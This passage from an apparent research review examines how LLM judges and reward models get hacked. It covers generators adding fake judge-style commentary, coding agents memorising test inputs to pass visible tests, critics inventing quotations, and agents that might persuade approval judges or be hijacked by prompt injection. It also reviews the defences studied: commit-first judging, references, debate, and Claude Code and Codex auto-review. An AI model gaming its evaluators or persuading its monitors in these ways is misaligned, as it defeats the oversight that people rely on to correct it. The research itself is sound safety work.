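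The theorem guarantees failure only where every judge is likely to accept, so a veto can still work if one judge keeps rejecting answers that look right to the others.

### Judges that differ usefully

A judge is most likely to do this when it has evidence the others lack. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of their evaluator's prompts, accuracy no longer collapsed, and with the answer in only 1%, it declined only slightly. Giving one evaluator some correct answers therefore helped more than adding three evaluators from other families. Zhou found a similarly large improvement when a judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the generator's.

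Giving judges different tools or tasks can also make them differ. A judge that runs a program has information that a judge that only reads the code does not, and a judge that checks only whether an action was authorised may be less affected by how well the generator explains it. Different instructions can help too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, panels that varied other settings as well as the model had less bias than panels of the same size that varied only the model.

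Developers can check whether such a difference is useful by counting how many labelled bad outputs all the judges accept. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 to 300 labelled items. A developer who plans to train against the panel should repeat the count on outputs from the trained generator, because Zhou's panel looked much better before training than after.

The voting rule also has to give the different judge enough power. In the example above, suppose a test replaces one of the three judges and catches 90% of wrong answers, however polished they are. After training, a majority vote would still accept 83% of the wrong answers, because the other two judges would usually outvote the test. If any one judge could veto an output, the panel would accept only 8%.

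## Giving the judge something to check against

A judge without a reference answer can produce one by solving the task itself. In commit-first judging, the judge writes its own final answer before it uses the generator's, and the system accepts the generator's answer only if the two match. In blind solving, the judge never sees the generator's answer, and the system compares the two afterwards.

In July 2026, Zhou tried both on the grade-school answers that Qwen3-4B gave after training on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B was also the judge in every row of this table:

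| What the judge does | Miss rate | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | 89% | 128 |
| Follows an instruction to solve the problem itself, then scores the answer | 72% | 128 |
| Commits to its own answer, then compares | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The instruction to recompute and the commit-first procedure both show the judge the generator's answer and ask for nearly the same work. The instruction to recompute leaves the verdict to the judge, while the commit-first procedure makes the judge write its own answer in a fixed format and derives the verdict from that. The blind solver's miss rate of 1.2% amounts to accepting one wrong answer, since about 90 of the 128 answers were wrong. It accepted 97% of the correct answers. Its discrimination was 0.96, compared with 0.06 for the same model scoring answers it could see.

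Part of this improvement may come from extra reasoning. In a later experiment with a Gemma generator, Zhou gave the judge 256 tokens to score an answer it could see, but 2,048 tokens and written reasoning to solve the problem without seeing the answer. But reasoning alone doesn't reliably stop a judge from being influenced by what it has read. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that judges' scores shift towards earlier scores they have seen, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the one numerical case where it tested them.

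### A ceiling on the miss rate

Take a question that the generator got wrong. Call its answer *a*, and let *s* be the answer the judge commits to. The system accepts only if *s* = *a*, and since *a* is wrong, a match means that *s* is wrong too. The judge can therefore miss a wrong answer only on questions where it makes an error of its own:

miss rate ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on questions the generator got wrong).

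Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it worked alone, which caps the miss rate at about 7%. The measured rate was lower because the judge misses a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, and an arithmetic problem has many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so any error the judge makes will match the wrong answer it is checking, and the miss rate equals the judge's error rate.

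When the judge and the generator make the same mistakes, the miss rate also rises towards its upper limit. Blind solving would probably have let through many of the errors in the medical-image experiment by Jin and colleagues, where most of the models' fresh answers were consistent with the original error. A judge that commits to a wrong answer also rejects a correct one, so its false-alarm rate is its error rate on the questions the generator got right.

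The ceiling on the miss rate is based on the judge's accuracy when it works alone. If the generator's answer sways what the judge writes down, the judge makes more errors, and its miss rate can exceed the ceiling. A rate above the ceiling is therefore evidence of that influence. The judge told to recompute missed 72% of wrong answers, 65 percentage points above its ceiling of 7%.

By Zhou's calculation, an excess of Δ means that at least 2Δ² nats of information passed from the generator's answer into the judge's own answer. Here that is 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits. The calculation assumes that the judge solved the problem and then compared the answers. It may instead have scored the generator's answer as before, without solving the problem, but its verdict would still have depended on the answer it saw.

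This test can reveal influence but can't rule it out. A judge that solves only 40% of the problems has a ceiling of 60%, so the generator's answers could sway it considerably without pushing its miss rate that high.

### The blind answer as a training reward

Zhou then repeated the self-training experiment with the blind solver's verdict as the reward. In three runs of two rounds each, the blind solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary judge's verdict as the reward, the miss rate had risen from 65% to 89%.

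The result held for a second generator. When Gemma-3-12B trained with Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, the miss rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs. Qwen3-4B accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from Gemma's two hacked runs when it scored them directly, but 1% or less when it solved the same problems blind.

The blind reward prevented judge hacking but did not make the generator better at mathematics, since accuracy stayed roughly flat throughout. This reward can reinforce a wrong answer only if the judge would give the same answer. The runs were short, and the generator might learn to produce such answers with longer training.

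### When the judge can't solve the task

Code is harder to check this way because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Zhou repeated the best-of-N coding test with a judge that first committed to a sketch of an algorithm and then compared the generator's program with it. That comparison still takes judgement. With 16 programs per problem, committing first reduced the gap between pass rate and accuracy from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Results were similar when the judge had to commit to a complete, runnable program instead.

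Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found a sharper version of the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Each run produced 96 programs in 12 rounds, and the two best-scoring programs in each round served as the starting point for the next. Half the score came from tests that the search could see and half from the judge. This table counts the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests, in two runs per condition:

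| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge gave full marks to a program that merged intervals that don't touch, and cited the faulty line as a reason for the score. Having the judge commit to its own program first removed the problem. On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted malformed input, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final programs passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own program.

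Gozel recommends having the judge solve some tasks beforehand and scoring its solutions with hidden tests. In three attempts at each task, Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task and solved the interval task once. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times and overrated only 4 of 96 programs as an ordinary judge, so a larger model is not always the safer judge. Opus's single success on the interval task also suggests that luck contributed to its clean runs there, because each run relied on a single committed program.

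The experiment covered only four small tasks, and two were too easy to show judge hacking. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses such judges. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Twenty-four of the prompts were for tasks where it makes sense for the judge to commit to an answer, but none required it. Nine told the judge to work out the problem with the generator's answer in view, the approach that missed 72% of wrong answers in Zhou's test.

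### Reference answers

If the judge can't solve the task, a stronger model or a person can supply an answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this on requests that have no single right answer. Eleven open models chose between pairs of responses, and GPT-4o wrote the reference responses. The researchers also wrote a new prompt that told the judge how to use the reference, for instance to check facts. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people, averaged over five datasets:

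| Judge's prompt | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Existing prompt | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| New prompt | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The reference added 1.7 percentage points under the existing prompt and 5.4 under the new one, so it helped much more when the prompt told the judge how to use it. References that the judges wrote themselves helped less, with an average of 73.3%. Weaker judges gained most overall. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, although the new prompt alone raised it to 72.3%. Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with a reference than without one.

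References also helped when two models trained on their own verdicts. Their scores were about five points higher on one public benchmark, and two to five points higher on another, than after the same training without references. Weaker references, from GPT-4o-mini, also gave better results than training without any. But LLM judges score both benchmarks, so these results can't show whether references prevent judge hacking.

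A reference can mislead a judge when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Seeing the original article made the judges' complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

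Checking against the source material worked better. It raised three judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items accepted) from at most 0.59 to at least 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still caught 98% of the errors found with the full text.

Feedback from a judge that lacked the relevant material could make the output worse. In one test, a model revised its answers on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. A model told only to revise reached 87%. These measurements are better evidence than the theory behind them, because only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues recorded in advance and tested met their targets.

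*MARCH* (2026) combines source material with blind solving. One model extracts claims from the generator's response, and a checker uses the source documents to answer the corresponding questions without seeing that response.

### When the reference is wrong

Judges don't always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced the reference for science questions with a different answer and asked the models to judge by that. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it tended to rely on what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Failing to follow the reference matters most when the right answer has changed since the judge was trained.

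The opposite problem appeared in agents, which call software tools with values such as a booking number. Ma, Wang and colleagues studied judges that check these values in *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026). Developers often shorten an agent's history before passing it to the judge, which can remove the text that shows where a value came from. The researchers had a separate model read the full history, without seeing the value the agent proposed, and write down the expected value and its source for the judge.

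This reference raised the AUC for all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.22. In a harder test, the researchers hid the source of the correct value but left a wrong value visible. The judges' AUC was below 0.5 without the reference and at least 0.98 with it. More reasoning was not an adequate substitute for the reference. On one benchmark, with the full history available, a judge's AUC was 0.85 with neither, 0.90 with reasoning alone and 0.96 with the reference alone.

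As in Zhou's experiments, seeing the generator's answer first made results worse. The model writing the reference gave a wrong expected value up to six times as often when it could see the proposed value.

Ma and colleagues then put wrong values into correct references. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, judges accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer correct values and 20 to 58 points more wrong ones. These judges followed the reference while GPT-4o often didn't, perhaps because a model may have learned the answer to a science question in training but couldn't have learned a booking number. The researchers advise sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge.

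### Tests and tools

Persuasive text doesn't affect test programs, but a generator can pass them without doing the task. *SpecBench* measured this on 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then combined those features in ways the specification already required.

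The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

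A judge can also write and run code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge, TIR-Judge, to do this and revise its reasoning based on the results. But the judge still chooses what to run, so a convincing answer could lead it to choose an easy test. Writing the tests before reading the answer should reduce that risk.

### A reward model that changes with the generator

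*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating a reward model throughout training to keep it reliable as the generator changes. The method, R2M, gives the reward model the generator's internal activations as well as its text. After each update to the generator, R2M adjusts the small part of the reward model that combines the two and produces the score.

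For each prompt, R2M takes the response with the highest score, *r*₊, and the one with the lowest, *r*₋. It then reduces the loss

−log σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋),

where σ is the logistic function. This pushes the two scores further apart. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores of the whole group, since responses become more alike as training goes on.

Training with two different generators raised the reward model's accuracy on a set of preference labels from 72.3% to 77.4% with one and 78.6% with the other. The generators also won more comparisons on a public benchmark. Updating only the scoring layer, without the activations, helped less, so they probably carried useful information. But the preference labels came from AI feedback, and an LLM judge decided the benchmark comparisons.

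R2M is not an independent check, because its training pairs come from its own scores. If a response that fools the reward model gets the highest score, the update treats it as the better response and reinforces the mistake. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and an evaluator that adapt together may settle into a new, less visible form of judge hacking. They consider human preference data necessary to prevent this.

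*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the reward model and adds penalties to the reward. A separate language model reads the responses that training is reinforcing, looks for signs of judge hacking and writes rules against them. A judge applies these rules in later training, and the system drops a rule once the generator no longer breaks it. The method can only penalise patterns that the separate model recognises, so it may miss convincing mistakes.

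### Auditing with a hidden gold label

Whatever the judge checks against, developers still need gold labels to test whether the judge works. Zhou's hidden-anchor audit compares the judge's verdicts with gold labels that aren't used in the reward. At each stage of training, the developer has the judge grade the generator's answers to the same held-out questions, then records the judge's pass rate, the generator's true accuracy and the judge's miss rate. If the pass rate rises but accuracy doesn't, that is a sign of judge hacking.

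The audit needs enough questions to tell a real change from chance. With 128 questions and an accuracy of 20%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. That is small enough to detect a pass rate 20 points above accuracy, but detecting a difference of a few points takes more than a thousand questions.

The gold label also needs checking. Gozel ran the hidden tests on 16 deliberately broken programs, and they caught 15. But two of the tests required behaviour that the task descriptions didn't specify. Removing them didn't change the number of overrated programs in any run, but a larger error of this kind would have made correct programs look as if they had fooled the judge.

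### When there is no single answer to match

Exact matching suits few safety decisions because a harmless response can take many forms. Reducing the question to "safe" or "unsafe" makes matching possible, but any harmful output the judge mistakes for safe then gets through. Safety judges may still be able to follow the order used in commit-first judging, settling the standard before they read the output.

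A judge can check output against a rubric written beforehand. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a software project and wrote a checklist for the task. A judge then scored proposed patches against the checklist without running them. Choosing patches by these scores solved at least 3.5 percentage points more issues than the best alternative in the paper's comparison. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, stating the requirements also sharply reduced false alarms.

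A checklist could catch omissions that a judge would otherwise miss. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes a judge that approved a shopping agent's work even though the agent had added the first search result to the cart without filtering, sorting or checking out. A checklist based on the customer's request would have included those steps.

These results concern whether a task was done well. For safety, a rubric that the judge commits to in advance is still a proposal, which Zhou names as future work. The rubric would fix the questions, but the judge would still see the output when answering them, so plausible text can still sway each answer and the ceiling on the miss rate doesn't apply.

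Before seeing the agent's action, a judge could also predict the consequences of a request, such as which files should change or who should receive a message, and then compare the prediction with what the action would do. In the closest test, by Ma and colleagues, a model wrote the expected values without seeing the proposed ones. The test supports using this method to spot wrong values, but not to spot harm. If a user asks an agent to send confidential documents to a particular address, that address is the correct value even if sending them is dangerous.

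Rule checks are the easiest to make independent of the output's wording. A program can test whether a recipient is on an approved list or whether a command would delete files outside a project. Such checks already work in other software, but they cover only the dangers someone has anticipated and written down. Combining them with a rubric or prediction the judge has committed to might cover more, though none of these experiments measured how often the combination misses harmful outputs.

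A hidden audit could estimate what share of the outputs a judge accepts are harmful, using human labels in place of known answers. If one accepted output in a hundred is harmful, a random sample of 300 would contain only about three harmful ones, too few for a useful estimate. The audit would therefore need to include extra cases from requests likely to produce harm and report those results separately from the results for ordinary use.

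## Adding a critic that argues against the output

A second model, the critic, can also help a judge that has no reference answer. The critic looks for faults in the output, and the judge reads its objections before deciding. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the method could in principle work on tasks where no reference exists.

### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018 and called it debate. In the version most recent studies use, the generator answers a question and the critic attacks the answer. In longer versions, the generator then writes a rebuttal. A judge with frozen weights reads the exchange and decides whether the original answer is right. If the generator's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*, so one can gain only what the other loses.

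A critic is rewarded for changing the judge's verdict, so it has an incentive to search for what the judge overlooked, whereas a second judge on a panel often makes the same mistakes as the first. A critic can also make the judge's task easier by giving it a single claim to check instead of a whole solution to search for mistakes. In one mathematics problem from the experiments below, the generator's claimed minimum required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root at that value, and the judge rejected the answer.

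*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) summarises the theoretical case. If the number of debate rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a limited judge can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Some of these problems are thought to have full solutions far too long for the judge to read. But the result assumes ideal debaters and a reliable judge. It doesn't show that training produces such debaters or that a language model is such a judge.

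### Training with a critic

An early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used reading-comprehension questions and hid the text from the judge, so debaters could help simply by quoting it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, gave the judge the whole problem. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on a model's verdicts.)

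One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic under different prompts, and training updated it in both roles. The problems resembled those of the AIME competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each answer, and the generator's reward was the share in its favour. The generator and critic could reason in private, but the judge saw only their final text, and the critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

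| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge in place of known answers.

The researchers tracked the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. In the terms used earlier, with *D* for discrimination, *a* for the generator's accuracy and *p* for the pass rate,

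MCC = *D* √( *a*(1 − *a*) / *p*(1 − *p*) ).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy dropped after its peak while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to add commentary that read as if the judge or a critic had written it, and about 90% of its answers included this by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

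The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the published statistics suggest. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because they treated several answers to the same question as independent. They also used the known answers to locate each peak, which a developer without those answers couldn't do. It therefore matters more that accuracy didn't fall after the peak.

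Slower training may explain part of that stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's answers. But slower learning would not obviously raise the peak. When the researchers matched each player against earlier and later versions of its opponent, both seemed to have mostly stopped improving after about 40% of training.

Two remedies that took less compute failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two answers sped up hacking, because the judge often preferred an answer for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made it decline faster.

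### Weaker judges and an extra round

The DeepMind researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The generator hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and following the critic with a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly as high as the normal judge's with a critic alone. The critic had already maintained the normal judge's performance, and adding a rebuttal gave no advantage.

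The arguments were often poor. With the weakened judge, the critic regularly invented quotations or falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations. The judge nevertheless focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

Wang's experiments, which had no critic, also suggest that training fools weaker judges sooner. The table shows how many steps the half-billion-parameter generator needed, on average, to reach a hacking depth of 0.5, halfway from the judge's starting miss rate to 100%:

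| Judge family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 19 steps (1.5B) | 192 steps (7B) |
| Llama 3 | 39 steps (3B) | 44 steps (8B) |
| OLMo-2 | 19 steps (1B) | 25 steps (7B) |

The figure of 192 is an estimate, since three of the four runs ended before reaching that depth. Size does not reliably predict how long a judge lasts across model families, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge lasted longer than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. These results also do not show that the gap in ability between judge and generator determines how long a judge lasts, and Wang's planned comparisons contradicted that explanation.

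### Players instructed to mislead

In another set of runs, the DeepMind researchers instructed the generator to give convincing but wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but with or without a critic, training raised it to about the same peak as under the normal instructions. The critic again helped keep the judge reliable. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way for the generator to win than following the instruction.

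They also told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The generator's peak accuracy was again about the same, but the judge performed worse. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors.

These are mild tests, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a tendency a model has learned. In the blog post that accompanies *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try their hardest to win. Two models that already share a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge, so the researchers propose starting debate training before a model has one.

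### When the critic hacks the judge

The main difficulty is that the critic can also learn to win by persuasion. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer. The judge favoured the longer text, so the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

A critic can also hack the judge by persuading it to reject correct answers, and a low miss rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) can hide this. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 0.35. A good critic might change the rates to 90% and 25%, which raises discrimination to 0.65. A critic that wins almost regardless of the answer might change them to 5% and 3%. The miss rate is then only 3%, but discrimination falls to 0.02, and the generator gets nearly the same average reward whether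 it is right or wrong.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the answer before choosing its attack, while the generator has to write an answer that will withstand any attack. One prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the answer.

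The researchers solved this with the word limit, adding a penalty that grew with the number of words over it. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic's hidden reasoning could still be long.

A critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. That many words may be enough to point out a false step in a competition problem, but a fault that depends on several distant parts of a long program could take far more to explain. The researchers also needed some trial and error to balance the game, and they could see accuracy collapse because they had the correct answers. On a task without known answers, a developer might not notice that the critic was winning too easily.

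A further experiment suggests that a critic may be able to tell whether a solution is correct and still struggle to persuade the judge. The researchers trained the critic alone, using known answers. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

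They regard judge hacking as the likely default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players.

### Why the results of 2026 differ

Wells and colleagues ran the most similar experiment, training debaters on mathematics against a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen at once because a judge that is nearly useless for deciding which answers to accept can still reward accuracy. In the example above, the judge accepts only 5% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones, so correct answers still receive slightly more reward on average.

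The DeepMind researchers point to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of their problems, whereas the DeepMind generator still had much to learn. Wells and colleagues then limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens, and this limit may matter at least as much, since DeepMind's critic hacked the judge without one. Neither study changed only one of these conditions, so it's unclear which matters more.

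Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, simulated optimisation by selecting from a model's outputs instead of training it. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A smaller model judged the exchanges, and the researchers selected the solutions that won most often and the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most.

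On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop, but selecting the strongest critiques did not detectably improve accuracy further. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where giving the generator more tokens to think with worked better than debate.

This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary finding that critics with fixed weights did no better than no critic. But selection can only choose among solutions the generator already writes, while training can teach the generator a trick that works on every question, and a fixed critic may not keep up. The critics in the selection experiment also had no private reasoning and often raised several false objections before finding a real one. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a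 small benefit from a better critic.

The DeepMind method discards the critic after training and keeps only the generator's first answer. A developer who wants to use a critic to check outputs needs to know whether it improves individual verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this without training, and let the critic agree with the generator. The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, cutting the miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with a judge that saw only the generator's defence of its answer.

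Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added three pairings in mathematics and counted five successes in eight. The next table gives their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and wrong answers:

| Task and judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
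| Logic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Whether debate helped depends on what it is compared with. Debate counts as a success for gpt-oss-20B in mathematics because the judge did better with it than when the generator defended itself, but the judge did at least as well with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, a critique clearly helped in only the first four rows.

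In the original five pairings, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. When gpt-oss-20B judged programming problems without a critic, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. That fell to between 16% and 31% when there was a critic, because the judge had started summarising the critic's opinion instead.

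Even judges that benefited from the critic tended to follow it when it was wrong. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall (the share of cases in a class that the judge identifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably due to harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues also suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. One commenter objected that a critic free to agree is closer to another grader than to an opponent. Such a critic has less reason to invent faults, but these tests can't show what it would learn if training rewarded it for persuading the judge.

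Rebuttals added nothing in these tests, so a developer can get most of the benefit from one independent critique, as long as the critic outperforms the judge on labelled examples.

### Judging claims outside mathematics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, one true and one false. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing only one side didn't help. Among the LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

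Weak judges may do worse with an adversarial format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3% better when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did about 3% to 4% better with debate. This fits poorly with DeepMind's finding that the weakened judge gained most from an extra round. However, that judge was helping to train a generator, and its individual verdicts were still less reliable than the normal judge's.

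None of these experiments tested whether a critic helps a judge catch dangerous output. A judge can check a disputed calculation, but whether an action is too risky may depend on facts and values that neither player can prove. The DeepMind researchers expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones in such cases. Rewarding a critic for every rejection could also teach it to make harmless actions sound dangerous, so a safety test would have to measure false alarms as well as misses.

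## Automatic approval of actions in coding agents

A mistaken command from a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can delete a user's data or publish a password. Both products originally asked the user before taking risky steps, but since spring 2026 users of both have been able to let an LLM judge decide instead. Tests of these judges are among the few that measure how often a judge misses harmful actions rather than wrong answers.

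User approval was already a weak check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. Without an LLM judge, these users would have no review of their agents' actions.

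### Which actions reach the judge

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). It became the default on several subscription plans in August. By late November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Each action goes through these steps, and the first one that applies decides:

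1. The user's own rules allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code to run.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review, apart from a few exceptions such as changes to Claude's own settings. Anthropic's reason is that users can inspect these edits through version control, which records every change.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

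The judge works in two stages. The first outputs yes or no in a single token and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage gets the same input, reasons step by step and can overrule the first. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so it is often from the same model family as the agent and can be the same model.

Some rules are absolute, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders. Users can lift other rules, but only by naming the action they want to allow. As Anthropic explains, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

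An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent, which treats the assignment as a user's request. The judge therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, while it is still clear that the user didn't write it, and reviews the work at the end.

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and, in the standard setup, cuts off the network. When Codex needs to do something outside these limits, it makes a request, and a separate reviewer agent approves or denies it. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions and, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

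*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

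### Hiding the agent's explanations

Auto mode's judge reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, meaning the actions it has already taken and the commands it proposes to run. Claude Code removes the agent's prose from the judge's input, because an agent could otherwise persuade the judge with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier".

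It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages. These results can contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted by an attacker to take control of the agent. A separate detector scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text, but the judge never reads them. Anthropic argues that the judge seldom needs to, since an action such as sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever prompted it.

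This also limits what the judge can check. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the judge can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injected text.

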